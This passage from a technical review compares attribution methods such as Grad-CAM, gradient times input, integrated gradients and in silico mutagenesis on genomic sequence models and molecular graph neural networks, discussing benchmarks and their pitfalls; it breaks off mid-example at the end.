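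Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients over all positions, which works poorly for DNA. Suppose a channel detects part of a motif and has an activation of 2 both at the centre of the sequence and near the edge, but the gradient is 0.9 at the centre and 0.1 near the edge. Gradient times activation gives scores of 1.8 and 0.2. If these are the channel's only two positions, Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by the average gradient of 0.5 and gives each position a score of 1. These scores no longer show that the network's output is more sensitive to the channel at the centre. Averaging causes the same problem when a motif affects the output only next to another motif.

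Prakash and colleagues compared gradient times activation with Grad-CAM at the first layer. On the DeepSEA network, gradient times activation did better by what they call "very large margins". On Basset it did better by a large margin for three cell lines and a small one for a fourth, but slightly worse for K562. Basset's first-layer filters span 19 letters, enough to recognise many motifs whole, while DeepSEA's span only 8 and usually have to work in combination. A filter's importance therefore depends more on its neighbours in DeepSEA, so Grad-CAM's averaging does more damage there. Part of the gap may also arise because Grad-CAM discards negative scores, while the version of gradient times activation in this test kept them.

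This would also explain the earlier result. Zheng and colleagues inserted a TAL1 motif at a random position in a sequence of 1,000 letters, and the network only had to detect whether it was there, regardless of position. The motif's core is six letters long, so a single 8-letter filter may be able to recognise it. Using a single weight per channel loses little on such a task.

DeepLIFT at the first layer consistently beat gradient times activation there, and sometimes beat DeepLIFT applied to the DNA letters. The choice of layer mattered, as it did in the tests by Rao and colleagues on photographs.

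### Genetic variants and height

A more recent genomic benchmark favours an even simpler method. Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, trained networks to predict height from about 550,000 genetic variants in roughly 300,000 participants of the UK Biobank, a large medical database. Each variant is a place in the genome where people differ by one letter, and its value is the number of copies of a particular letter that a person carries (0, 1 or 2). This benchmark has no motifs, and it ranks variants by their absolute scores, averaged over the whole test population of about 33,000 people.

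Reynolds and Pan used the participants' real heights to generate 400 artificial variants that count as correct, each weakly associated with height (planned correlations between 0.018 and 0.070). In the 100 additive variants, every copy has the same effect. In the 100 dominant ones, a single copy has the full effect, and in the 100 recessive ones, two copies are needed for any effect. The last 100 form pairs that have an effect only in combination. Recall is the share of the 400 variants that appear in the top 1% of the ranking. To estimate precision, Reynolds and Pan trained another network on the real variants plus an equal number of decoys, made by shuffling genotypes between people, and counted how many decoys reached the top 1%. They also measured how stable the scores were across ten separately trained networks. The composite score is the geometric mean of these three measures.

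| Method | Recall, dominant | Recall, recessive | Precision | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.64 |

All three methods found every additive variant and about a fifth of the paired ones. The low figure for pairs may be due to the networks as much as the methods, since no attribution can reveal an interaction that a network has not learned. Simple linear regression on one variant at a time found 83% of the dominant variants, more than twice as many as integrated gradients without smoothing. The planted variants are also easier to find than real ones in one respect. Neighbouring variants in real DNA tend to be inherited together, and *Transformer models in genomics* notes that attributions are sensitive to such correlations.

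Saliency's lead probably has little to do with the path used by integrated gradients. DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP, a method that samples points between the input and baselines, had almost exactly the same results as integrated gradients, with composite scores of 0.53. All three multiply by the difference between the input and the baseline, but Reynolds and Pan's formula for saliency contains only the derivative.

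Their baseline is the most common genotype, which is zero copies for any variant whose rarer letter makes up less than a third of all copies. People without the rarer letter then score zero, so a rare variant has a low average score even if the network responds strongly to it. Suppose a rare variant has a slope of 3 and differs from the baseline by 0.12 copies on average, while a common variant has a slope of 1 and differs by 0.6. Saliency ranks the rare variant first, 3 to 1, but in a linear model integrated gradients rank the common one first, 0.6 to 0.36. The planted dominant variants were also rare, carried by only 10 to 14% of people. A low score correctly reflects how little such a variant contributes to the average person's prediction, but the benchmark counts it as a miss.

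The effect of SmoothGrad fits this account. Reynolds and Pan attribute the improvement to less noisy gradients, but smoothing raised saliency's overall recall only from 0.585 to 0.588, which would be odd if noisy gradients were the main problem. Adding noise to the inputs also moves non-carriers away from the baseline, so rare variants no longer get scores of exactly zero. Gradient times input was not tested, but it would probably have scored closer to integrated gradients than to saliency, because both methods multiply the slopes by nearly the same values.

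## Tests against mutations, computed and measured

Planted motifs show which letters ought to matter, but a network may not use all of those letters. In silico mutagenesis avoids this problem by testing the network directly. It takes 3L forward passes for a sequence of L letters, but a single gradient can estimate all the results.

In one-hot encoding, changing an A to a C lowers the A slot from 1 to 0 and raises the C slot from 0 to 1. Let g_A, g_C, g_G and g_T be the four partial derivatives at that position. To first order, losing the A changes the output by −g_A and gaining the C changes it by g_C, so

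effect of A → C ≈ g_C − g_A

One forward and one backward pass give all 4L derivatives, and subtracting them gives 3L estimated mutation effects. Gradient times input needs the same two passes but uses only g_A.

Suppose two positions both hold an A, and the derivatives for A, C, G and T are (5, 4, 4.5, 4.5) at the first and (1, −2, −2, −2) at the second. Gradient times input scores the positions 5 and 1. But the estimated effects of mutating the first A to C, G or T are −1, −0.5 and −0.5, while the estimated effect of any mutation of the second A is −3. Gradient times input ranks the two positions in the wrong order if the goal is to find which letter the prediction depends on more.

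### The part of the gradient that all four letters share

The first position scores 5 mainly because its four derivatives have a common component of 4.5. This is the arbitrary offset described earlier for linear models. Training data cannot determine it, because the four slots never rise together in real sequences. Lowering all four derivatives by 5 would change the score from 5 to 0 without changing the estimated mutation effects. In a deep network, the offset can also depend on the rest of the sequence, so it can vary from position to position.

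As before, subtracting the mean of the four derivatives removes the offset, so the first A scores 5 − 4.5 = 0.5. This corrected score is also a summary of the estimated mutations:

g_A − (g_A + g_C + g_G + g_T)/4 = −¼ · [(g_C − g_A) + (g_G − g_A) + (g_T − g_A)]

The square bracket is the sum of the three estimated effects, or three times their average. The average loss from a mutation is therefore 4/3 of the corrected score. In the example, this is 4/3 · 0.5 = 0.67, the average of 1, 0.5 and 0.5.

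The derivation comes from *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments* (Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi, 2024). They point out that Majdandzic and colleagues had proposed the same subtraction in 2023 to remove the part of the gradient that points away from all valid inputs. Shrikumar and colleagues' earlier advice to centre the first-layer weights has the same effect, except possibly near the ends of a sequence.

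Majdandzic and colleagues tested the correction on simulated sequences of 200 letters with planted motifs. They trained four types of convolutional network, each from 50 random starting points. The correction consistently improved saliency, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and expected gradients on three measures of agreement with the planted motifs. At 20 to 40% of positions, the gradient pointed more than 30 degrees away from the directions in which real sequences can vary, and at 5 to 15% the angle was more than 60 degrees. The gradient (5, 4, 4.5, 4.5) is an extreme case, with an angle of more than 85 degrees.

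Larger random starting weights made these angles larger. This suggests that much of the offset is left over from initialisation, since fitting the data doesn't require removing it. The correction often makes only a small improvement on an individual sequence, because many of the affected positions already had low scores. Majdandzic and colleagues also warn that it doesn't remove other kinds of noise.

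The offset also cancels when the baseline has a whole letter at each position and the four slots' scores are summed. If the baseline has a G where the sequence has an A, the position's integrated gradients score is the averaged g_A minus the averaged g_G. This may be another reason shuffled baselines work better than zeros on DNA.

### Agreement with full mutagenesis

Sasse and colleagues compared the one-gradient estimate with full mutagenesis on a network that predicts how accessible a stretch of DNA is in 81 types of mouse immune cell. The network reads 251 letters of DNA and was trained on 286,000 accessible regions. They compared the two methods on 9,158 regions from a chromosome left out of training, which gave 741,798 pairs of attribution maps.

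The average correlation between the estimated and computed mutation effects was 0.70, and 87% of the maps had a correlation of at least 0.6. The uncorrected gradient always correlated less well. When each map was reduced to one score per position, gradient times input was closer to full mutagenesis than the uncorrected gradient had been across all four letters, but the corrected scores were still better.

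The time savings grow with the length of the sequence. For ten sequences, Sasse and colleagues measured:

| Length in letters | Full mutagenesis | One-gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 251 | 3.3 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
| 1,000 | 22 seconds | 0.15 seconds |
| 5,000 | 238 seconds | 0.23 seconds |
| 20,000 | 102 minutes | 0.75 seconds |

A correlation of 0.70 means that the estimates account for about half of the variance in the computed effects. Sasse and colleagues argue that this is good enough because copies of the same network disagree more. When they trained a network from four random starting points, full mutagenesis results from one copy correlated only 0.58 with those from another. For a biologist who uses one network to learn about cells, this variation is a larger source of error than the approximation, but the approximation still adds its own error. The variation between copies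 is irrelevant to someone who wants to explain one particular network.

### Why better networks can be harder to approximate

The agreement changed during training. It reached 0.85 after seven passes through the data, before the network had reached its best accuracy on new sequences. At the best accuracy, after eleven passes, it had fallen to 0.71. Changes to the network and the training method also mattered:

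| Change | Correlation with full mutagenesis | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | |
| ReLU units throughout | 0.61 | no worse |
| Max pooling | 0.66 | no worse |
| Squared error as the training loss | 0.76 | worse |
| AdamW, an optimiser with weight decay | 0.82 | worse |

Sasse and colleagues suspect that a network first learns simple effects of single letters, which a gradient describes well, and later learns interactions between letters, which a gradient doesn't describe well. They suggest finding sequences with strong interactions by checking where the gradient-based estimate disagrees with full mutagenesis.

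However, an interaction alone does not always cause an error. Suppose a network detects the stop codon TAA, which ends the translation of an RNA into protein, by computing T₁ · A₂ · A₃. At TAC, the derivative is 1 for an A in third place and 0 for the C. The estimated effect of changing C to A is therefore 1, which is the exact change in the output.

Another network might compute 2 · ReLU(T₁ + A₂ + A₃ − 2.5), which also gives 1 for TAA and 0 for every other codon. At TAC the sum is only 2, so the unit is off and every derivative is zero. The estimated effect of changing the C to an A is therefore 0, although this change creates a stop codon and raises the output by 1. At TAA the slope is 2, so the estimated drop in output from changing the last A to a C is 2, twice the real drop.

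These two detectors give the same output for every real sequence and differ only on fractional letters. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends partly on how the network responds to inputs that don't exist, and subtracting the mean doesn't help. The example is also consistent with Sasse and colleagues' finding that agreement was lower with ReLU units, whose slope changes abruptly, although predictions were no worse.

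### Averaging over part of a path

Averaging gradients between the original letter and its replacement might help if the slope changes between them. Valencia and Hendrix (2023) tested this in *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture*, using networks that predict whether an RNA codes for a protein. One network was trained only to classify RNAs. The other was also trained to output the protein's sequence, with extra weight on its beginning, and it classified better, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.961 against 0.911.

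They developed a variant called mutation-directed integrated gradients. To estimate the effect of mutating letters to G, the method starts at the real sequence and moves towards a sequence made entirely of Gs, but it stops after a fraction β of the distance. It then multiplies the difference between the averaged gradients by β:

estimated effect of A → G = β · (average g_G − average g_A)

The factor β makes all the scores smaller but doesn't affect their correlation with full mutagenesis. As β approaches zero, the averages approach the gradients at the real sequence, so the ranking becomes that of the one-gradient estimate. At β = 1, the path reaches the uniform sequence.

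Valencia and Hendrix tuned β on 412 RNAs. The best values were 0.1 for the simpler network and 0.25 for the better one, and the tuned method beat the one-gradient estimate. Some averaging therefore helped, but averaging over the whole path was not best, probably because the path changes nearly every letter at once, while the goal is to estimate the effect of changing a single letter.

They also tested ordinary integrated gradients with a baseline of 0.25 for each letter, but their printed formula is wrong even for a linear model. If the derivatives are 5 for A and 4 for C, mutating A to C has a real effect of −1, but the formula gives 0.25 · 4 + 0.75 · 5 = 4.75. This part of the comparison is therefore not evidence against integrated gradients in general.

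Results differed more between the networks than between the methods, and even the best method on the translating network did much worse than the worst method on the simpler one. The translating network, the better of the two, responded strongly when a mutation destroyed the start codon or created an early stop codon, while the simpler one hardly responded. These all-or-nothing effects resemble the second stop codon detector above and may explain why gradients described the translating network poorly.

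Sasse and colleagues' defence of the approximation probably fails here. Separately trained copies of the translating network gave similar results under full mutagenesis, with a median correlation of 0.857, compared with 0.526 for the simpler network. Because the copies' results varied so little, the approximation is likely to be the main source of error.

Averaging over many RNAs hid much of this error. When Valencia and Hendrix averaged the translating network's mutation effects by position, their approximation correlated 0.83 with full mutagenesis for coding RNAs and 0.97 for noncoding ones. The approximation could still help find patterns common to thousands of sequences. Their search through about 52,000 RNAs took slightly more than a day on a graphics processor, and they estimated that full mutagenesis would have taken 7 to 22 times as long. They recommend checking gradient estimates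 for individual mutations against direct changes to the input.

### Faster exact mutagenesis

Exact results don't always require 3L complete passes. *fastISM* (Nair, Shrikumar and colleagues, 2022) sped up full mutagenesis more than tenfold for common convolutional networks. Most of the computing time in these networks goes to convolutional layers, and changing one letter affects only a small part of each. The program recomputes that part and reuses the rest from the original sequence. Its documentation gives the example of a mutation in the middle of a 1,000-letter sequence. The first layer's filters span 19 letters, so at most 19 of its output positions change. The next step keeps the largest of every three values, so at most seven positions change there.

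Schreiber (2022), in *Accelerating in silico saturation mutagenesis using compressed sensing*, introduced a different shortcut called Yuzu. Compressed sensing reconstructs a signal that is mostly zeros from a few combined measurements, and it applies here because a mutation leaves most of a convolutional layer's outputs unchanged. In Sasse and colleagues' tests, Yuzu was ten times faster than ordinary mutagenesis on a network with three convolutional layers and five times faster on one with eight. Memory limits kept them from running it on sequences longer than 2,000 letters.

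Neither shortcut suits every network. In a transformer, attention lets each position influence every other, so one mutation can change the whole layer and leave little of the original computation to reuse. For short inputs and convolutional networks, the exact calculation may be fast enough that an approximation isn't worth its errors.

### Mutations at translation start sites

A cell starts translating an RNA at a start codon, usually ATG, and the letters around the codon, known as the Kozak sequence, affect whether translation starts there. In *Utilizing Mutations to Evaluate Interpretability of Neural Networks on Genomic Data*, Ozbulak, Kang and colleagues (2022) used a network that recognises start sites in human DNA. They took 1,195 real start sites that the network classified correctly and made all 600 possible single-letter changes outside the start codon in each. The network classified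 18,682 of the 717,000 mutated sequences as "not a start site".

For each of these sequences, they checked whether an attribution method gave its highest score to the mutated codon. For a mutation in the Kozak sequence, they accepted any position in that sequence. Four of the seven methods found the following shares of mutations:

| Method | All mutations | Kozak sequence | New stop codons | Other downstream mutations |
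|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 45.1% | 46.7% | 97.9% | 3.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 44.3% | 46.0% | 96.5% | 3.6% |
| DeepLIFT | 41.9% | 32.8% | 96.7% | 2.3% |
| Gradient SHAP | 36.4% | 43.1% | 78.1% | 3.0% |

Gradient times input was not among the seven. But if the network used ReLU units and LRP used its simplest rule, LRP and gradient times input are equivalent, so the first row applies to both. LRP's lead over integrated gradients is under one percentage point.

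The low scores in the last column don't necessarily mean that the attributions are wrong, even though choosing a codon at random would succeed about 1.5% of the time. The mutation that changes an answer may not be in the most important part of the sequence. Suppose the evidence for a start site adds up to 5 and the evidence against it to 4.9. A mutation worth −0.2 would change the answer, but a correct attribution should still give its highest scores to the larger pieces of evidence. A fairer test would compare each score with the size of the change in the output, including mutations that don't change the answer.

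The new stop codons are different because they probably change the output a lot. They also match known biology, since a premature stop codon ends translation early. The two Kozak positions that most influenced the network were also the two that laboratory work had identified. But Ozbulak and colleagues chose the mutations based on the network's outputs, so this is not a test against measured effects.

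### Comparison with laboratory measurements

Laboratory saturation mutagenesis is the physical counterpart of the computation. Researchers make versions of a DNA element with single letters changed and measure how active each version is. Comparing an attribution with these measurements mixes two errors, which one can separate by also running full mutagenesis on the network:

measured effect − estimated effect = (measured − computed) + (computed − estimated)

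The first bracket is the network's error in predicting the measured effect, and the second is the attribution method's error in estimating the network's response. Suppose a mutation lowers measured activity by 2 and the network's output by 0.5, and the gradient estimate of the change is −0.6. Nearly all of the disagreement between the estimate and the measurement comes from the network, so a better attribution method would not reduce it. If the gradient estimate were −2, it would match the measurement but be far from the network's actual change of −0.5.

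Correlations are harder to combine than individual errors. If computed effects correlate 0.6 with measurements and estimates correlate 0.7 with computed effects, the correlation between estimates and measurements can be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.99. Any one of these correlations does not determine the other two, so it is best for a study to report all three.

Few of the studies here make such a comparison. Valencia and Hendrix compared their computed effects with an index of how efficiently cells translate different codons for the same amino acid, and found a correlation of 0.449. Because they ran full mutagenesis, this result tests the network itself rather than a gradient approximation. Full mutagenesis can also show how stable the biology learned by a network is, because if separately trained networks still disagree, approximation error cannot be the cause. Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues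 note in *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics* that the amount of spurious importance in attribution maps varies from model to model.

Protein experiments allow a more direct comparison with measurements. *Neural networks to learn protein sequence–function relationships from deep mutational scanning data* trains networks on the measured activity of many mutated versions of a protein. It applies integrated gradients with the unmutated protein as the baseline and adds up the scores at each position. For a protein with one mutation, completeness makes the score of the mutated position equal to the network's predicted change, apart from numerical error in the sum, so the only other error is in the network's prediction. The method adds information only for proteins with several mutations, where it divides their joint effect among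 them.

### What recent sequence models use

Researchers' choice of method depends largely on the length of the input and the number of sequences. *Predicting gene expression using millions of yeast promoters reveals cis-regulatory logic* ran full mutagenesis on 80 positions, which took only 240 forward passes per sequence. The resulting motifs mostly agreed with those from Grad-CAM but were better defined. *Decoding exon inclusion in the human brain reveals more divergent splicing mechanisms* also used full mutagenesis, on 9,929 exons. The yeast study scored each letter by the average loss from its three mutations, while the splicing study subtracted the mean prediction over all four letters. For the letter present, the two scores differ only by the factor of 4/3 derived above.

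For CLIPNET, a model of where cells begin to copy DNA into RNA, *Dissection of core promoter syntax through single nucleotide resolution modeling* used DeepSHAP instead of mutagenesis because it requires less computation. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT-style scores over many baselines, in this case 100 shuffled regulatory sequences.

*Context-aware sequence-to-function model of human gene regulation* (Aksu and Vingron, 2026) presents Corgi, a model that reads about 524,000 letters at once. Full mutagenesis of one such sequence would take nearly 1.6 million forward passes. Aksu and Vingron instead scored the letters with gradient times input, as the Enformer and Borzoi teams had done for their earlier long-sequence models.

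Corgi also takes the expression levels of 2,891 regulatory genes as input, and Aksu and Vingron scored these with integrated gradients. Because the method multiplies by the expression level, a gene could score highly just by being very active. They therefore divided the scores by the expression levels and repeated the analysis, and important regulators still scored highly.

To study individual transcription factors, Aksu and Vingron either replaced a factor's binding sites with random DNA or lowered its expression level, then reran the model. They consider this more accurate than gradients, and it also shows the direction of the effect. But they had no measurements of real knockouts, so they stress that the experiment tests only whether the model is consistent with itself. The two kinds of simulated knockout agreed only modestly, with correlations of 0 to 0.3 for predicted RNA levels.

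Aksu and Vingron compared Corgi's predictions with real data on genetic variants associated with differences in gene activity between people. The predicted effects correlated significantly with the measured ones, even in tissues that were not in the training data, but the correlation was weaker for variants far from the gene. They computed the predicted effects by running the model on both versions of the DNA, so the test measures the model's error and is not evidence for or against gradient times input.

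### Redundant motifs

Full mutagenesis also has a limitation, because it changes only one letter at a time. If a sequence contains two copies of a motif and either is enough to activate a gene, every letter in both copies scores zero, as with the two smoke detectors earlier. Sasse and colleagues compare this to gene knockouts, where a related gene can take over the function of the missing one.

The one-gradient estimate also gives zeros if the output has saturated, so it can agree perfectly with full mutagenesis while both miss the motifs. If the two copies are also redundant in the cell, laboratory measurements of single mutations will miss them too.

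Testing all pairs of mutations would reveal the redundancy, but a 200-letter sequence has 179,100 double mutants, compared with 600 single ones. Replacing whole binding sites, as Aksu and Vingron did, takes far fewer runs but only works if researchers already know which sites to replace together. Sasse and colleagues also point to DeepLIFT, which can assign importance to both copies.

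## Tests on molecules with known active groups

A graph neural network can represent a molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Each atom starts with a list of numbers that encodes its element. Each layer updates an atom's numbers using messages computed from its neighbours' numbers. A readout function then combines all the atoms' numbers into one output, such as a prediction that the compound is toxic. Attribution methods score atoms or bonds by how much they contributed to this output.

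Many tests of these methods use mutagenicity, a compound's tendency to cause mutations in DNA. It differs from mutagenesis in the previous section, which means changing the letters of a sequence. The best-known dataset, MUTAG, has about 200 compounds from a 1991 study by Debnath and colleagues, and a larger successor has several thousand. Nitro groups (a nitrogen with two oxygens) and amino groups (a nitrogen with two hydrogens) can make a compound mutagenic, so researchers often treat the atoms in these groups as the correct explanation.

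### Why nitro groups are a weak answer key

The labels apply to whole compounds, not atoms, so treating the known groups as the correct answer means assuming that the network learned to use them. Debnath and colleagues studied nitro compounds specifically, so a nitro group alone can't separate the mutagenic compounds in MUTAG from the others. Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025) add in *B-XAIC Dataset* that such laboratory labels may depend on subtler factors than the known groups.

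Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer made a broader objection in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises the pitfalls they identified, one of which involves bias terms. Suppose every molecule contains either group A or group B, and the network computes

f = 1 − 2 · (1 if B is present, otherwise 0)

For a molecule with group A, the network's output of 1 comes from the constant alone. The network classifies perfectly without using A, so a test that requires attribution to A penalises a correct attribution, as in the earlier image test with two shapes.

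A method can also score well without showing how the network works. If the expected atoms always lie next to a particular node, a method that highlights that node's nearest neighbours will do well. And if a network performs poorly, a bad explanation may be due to the network rather than the attribution method.

A benchmark's reference explanation may be correct without being the only correct one. A common synthetic test attaches five-node "houses", each a square with a triangle on top, to a random graph and treats the whole house as the correct explanation. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that for several types of node, the square or the triangle alone leads to the correct prediction nearly as reliably as the whole house. A method that highlights only the triangle would score lower for leaving out nodes that the network may not need.

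*Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) therefore separates plausibility, which is agreement with the expected explanation, from fidelity, which is agreement with the network's own predictions. The two often agree. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) used three datasets with expected explanations, one of them on mutagenicity, and found that methods ranked similarly when compared with those explanations and with the network's behaviour. This makes the expected explanations more credible on average, but it can't show whether a particular nitro group influenced a particular prediction.

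### The 2020 comparison

In *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (2020), Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues generated labels from chemical rules instead of using laboratory labels. One task was to detect a benzene ring, and another was to detect whether a molecule contains both fluoride and a carbonyl group (a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen). They balanced the data so that every combination of present and absent groups was equally common, so a network that detected only one of the two groups would make many errors.

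Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues trained networks with 195 configurations and evaluated attributions on the most accurate 10%, all of which exceeded 95% on their prediction tasks. Class activation maps and integrated gradients located the right atoms most accurately across tasks and network types, ahead of gradient times input. They recommended class activation maps for networks that support them and integrated gradients for the rest.

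A class activation map is itself closely related to gradient times input. It requires a network that adds up the atoms' final activations and applies one linear layer to the sum:

f = Σⱼ Σ_c w_c · a_jc + constant

Here a_jc is activation c of atom j, and the map's score for atom j is Σ_c w_c · a_jc. This is gradient times activation at the last layer, since the derivative of f with respect to a_jc is w_c. A single gradient is exact there because the rest of the computation is linear. However, the final activations already contain messages from other atoms, so the map doesn't show where that information came from.

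Integrated gradients used a "null graph" as its baseline, which kept the molecule's bonds but marked every atom and bond type as unspecified. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues added null graphs with random labels to the training data, which trained the networks to make neutral predictions on the baseline. This gave integrated gradients an advantage over gradient times input, so comparing the two methods doesn't isolate the effect of averaging gradients.

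They also shuffled a growing share of the training labels to make the networks worse at finding benzene. A faithful attribution should then highlight benzene less accurately. With one common type of network, class activation maps behaved this way and gradient times input did not. Attribution accuracy also declined late in training, even without overfitting. Sasse and colleagues later found, similarly, that gradients became worse at approximating mutagenesis.

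### B-XAIC

B-XAIC has 50,000 drug-like molecules and seven tasks, again with labels from explicit rules. Three tasks test whether a molecule contains boron, phosphorus or a halogen. The others involve larger structures, such as an indole (two fused rings), a set of 480 patterns that often cause false positives in drug screening, or more than four rings.

To check whether their best network used the expected atoms, Proszewska and colleagues replaced those atoms with carbon. The network's F1 score fell from 99.8% to 0% for boron and from 99.3% to 8.6% for indoles, but only from 94.0% to 39.6% for the screening patterns. The network evidently needs the expected atoms in the simpler tasks, but Proszewska and colleagues acknowledge that it may also use others.

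They scored methods separately on molecules with and without the relevant pattern. They used the area under the ROC curve for molecules with the pattern. A method passed on a molecule without the pattern if no atom's score was an outlier, because no atom should matter more than the rest. The table shows results for atom scores, averaged over tasks. SubgraphX, included for comparison, searches for influential groups of atoms.

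| Method | Pattern present: area under ROC curve | Pattern absent: share passed |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| SubgraphX | 0.74 | 0.94 |

The differences among the three gradient methods in the first column are much smaller than the variation between tasks. So averaging gradients along a path brought almost no improvement on trained networks in these tests, and integrated gradients flagged more atoms in molecules without the pattern.

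The second column is harder to interpret. Proszewska and colleagues point out that an output can be unevenly sensitive to atoms even when none of them is relevant to the rule. If the network has this uneven sensitivity, a method that correctly shows it will fail the test. The test also passes any method that gives every atom zero, regardless of how the network behaves.

### Fourteen networks with hand-set weights

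In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) built 14 networks that each detect one chemical pattern, setting the weights by hand so there was no doubt about what each network detects. They chose the patterns from a published list of 4,860 substructures. They left out any with rings because ordinary message passing cannot reliably detect specific rings.

Each message in these networks is a product of three terms:

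message = ReLU(sender) · ReLU(receiver) · ReLU(bond)

The weights make a term 1 if the atom or bond is of the required kind and 0 otherwise. The receiving atom adds up its messages, adds a bias and applies ReLU. For example, a unit detects a nitrogen with at least four carbon neighbours by counting the carbons and subtracting 3, so four carbons give ReLU(4 − 3) = 1 and three give 0. Later layers combine such units into larger patterns, and the largest pattern takes seven layers.

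For every pattern, Matuszek and colleagues tested the network on more than five million molecules without the pattern, including near misses that share much of its local structure. They also tested it on up to five million molecules with the pattern, although their source had only 24 for the rarest one. The networks made no errors. This makes a hidden shortcut very unlikely, though it doesn't formally rule one out. If an attribution ranks an atom outside the pattern above one inside it, the attribution method is therefore at fault, at least when judged by the network's decision rule.

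### How the readout can remove the gradient

After the last layer, each atom has several activations that must all be positive for the pattern to be present. Let pᵢ be the product of these activations at atom i. It is positive only if atom i meets every condition, and the molecule contains the pattern if this is true of at least one atom. Matuszek and colleagues tested two readouts:

r₁ = max(p₁, …, pₙ)

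r₂ = ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − p₁) · … · ReLU(1 − pₙ))

Both give a positive output when the pattern is present and 0 when it is absent, but their gradients differ. For r₁, the chain rule gives

∂r₁/∂x = ∂p_m/∂x

where m is the atom with the largest p. If a molecule contains two copies of the pattern, only one receives any gradient. The other copy scores zero, although it would be enough to produce the same classification by itself.

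For r₂, the chain rule adds up the routes through all the atoms. While the outer ReLU is active, the factor for atom k is

∂r₂/∂p_k = s_k · (product of ReLU(1 − pᵢ) over all other atoms i)

where s_k is the slope of ReLU at 1 − p_k. Suppose atom m completes the pattern and p_m = 2. Then 1 − p_m is negative, so s_m is 0 and no gradient passes through atom m. For every other atom, the product contains ReLU(1 − p_m), which is also 0. No gradient reaches any input, so saliency and gradient times input give every atom a score of zero. This is saturation, produced here by the readout alone.

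When p_m = 1, the input lies exactly on the bend of the ReLU, where software sets the slope to 0 by convention. If this is the only copy of the pattern, lowering p_m slightly would lower the output by the same amount. Taking the gradient just before the bend, for example with all features at 99% of their values, could therefore give the pattern's atoms nonzero scores. Integrated gradients already include gradients from this region.

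### Scores on the hand-built networks

Matuszek and colleagues added up the absolute scores of each atom's input features and measured how well they separated the pattern's atoms from the rest. All three gradient methods were nearly equal with r₁, but only integrated gradients worked with r₂. These are areas under the ROC curve, averaged over molecules that contain the pattern:

| Pattern | Saliency, r₁ | Gradient times input, r₁ | Integrated gradients, r₁ | Saliency, r₂ | Gradient times input, r₂ | Integrated gradients, r₂ |
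|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (the largest) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.986 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.992 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.995 |
| 10 | 0.870 | 0.870 | 0.870 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Mean of all 14 | 0.972 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.999 |

Matuszek and colleagues illustrate the collapse with a molecule containing Pattern 4, an ester connected by a short chain to a nitrogen with two ethyl groups. Gradient times input and saliency returned nothing for it, while integrated gradients ranked every atom in the pattern above the others. With r₂, gradient times input was no better than chance on all 14 patterns. It still got a perfect result on molecules without the pattern, so that test is easy to pass.

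Pattern 10 has the lowest scores with r₁. It is a carbon with one hydrogen and three other neighbours, so a molecule can easily contain several copies, but the maximum passes gradient to only one of them. Integrated gradients with r₁ have the same problem, because all features grow together along the path, so the same copy can stay the largest throughout.

The near ties with r₁ also fit the theorem by Hesse and colleagues. Pattern 12 is an aldehyde group, in which a carbon has one hydrogen, a double bond to oxygen and a single bond to another atom. Its network multiplies two conditions, each a product of three terms. If neither condition uses a bias, scaling all the inputs by t multiplies r₁ by t⁶, so gradient times input equals six times integrated gradients and the two methods rank the atoms identically. Both methods score 0.980 on this pattern.

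### Errors from partly present atoms

With r₂, integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in every tested molecule for 11 of the 14 patterns. The main exception was Pattern 4, where 173 of 1,137 molecules had at least one ranking error.

Matuszek and colleagues traced one of these errors to a methyl carbon outside the pattern, attached to the pattern's nitrogen. This carbon gives the nitrogen four carbon neighbours instead of the usual three, and the network has separate units for the two cases. The network recognises the pattern when the extra carbon is fully present or fully absent. When the carbon is partly present, the units for both cases may fail to detect the pattern, and the output can drop to 0.

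No molecule contains part of an atom, but the path from the zero baseline consists of nothing else. When all features are at a fraction α of their values, each of the four messages to the nitrogen is α³, and the four-carbon unit computes

ReLU(4α³ − 3)

This stays at 0 until α is about 0.91 and then climbs to 1. During the climb, increasing the extra carbon's features raises the output, so integrated gradients give that carbon credit. In this molecule, it scored higher than two atoms that belong to the pattern. Prakash and colleagues suspected the same kind of problem with fractional DNA letters.

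### A network built to mislead integrated gradients

Matuszek and colleagues then deliberately made the problem worse by rebuilding the aldehyde detector with six layers instead of one. The first layer detects suitable carbons and oxygens, and also switches on a marker at every atom that has a neighbour. The next four layers copy these activations forward, multiplying each copy by the neighbours' markers. The last layer checks for the double bond. In real molecules with more than one atom, every marker is on, so the four middle layers never change the decision. The new network made no errors on a million molecules.

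A simplified version of one copying step shows why the credit spreads. Let a be the carbon's activation, c₁ the marker of the oxygen and c₂ the marker of an atom outside the pattern. With an output that levels off at 1, as r₂ does, the step computes

f = min(1, a · (c₁ + c₂))

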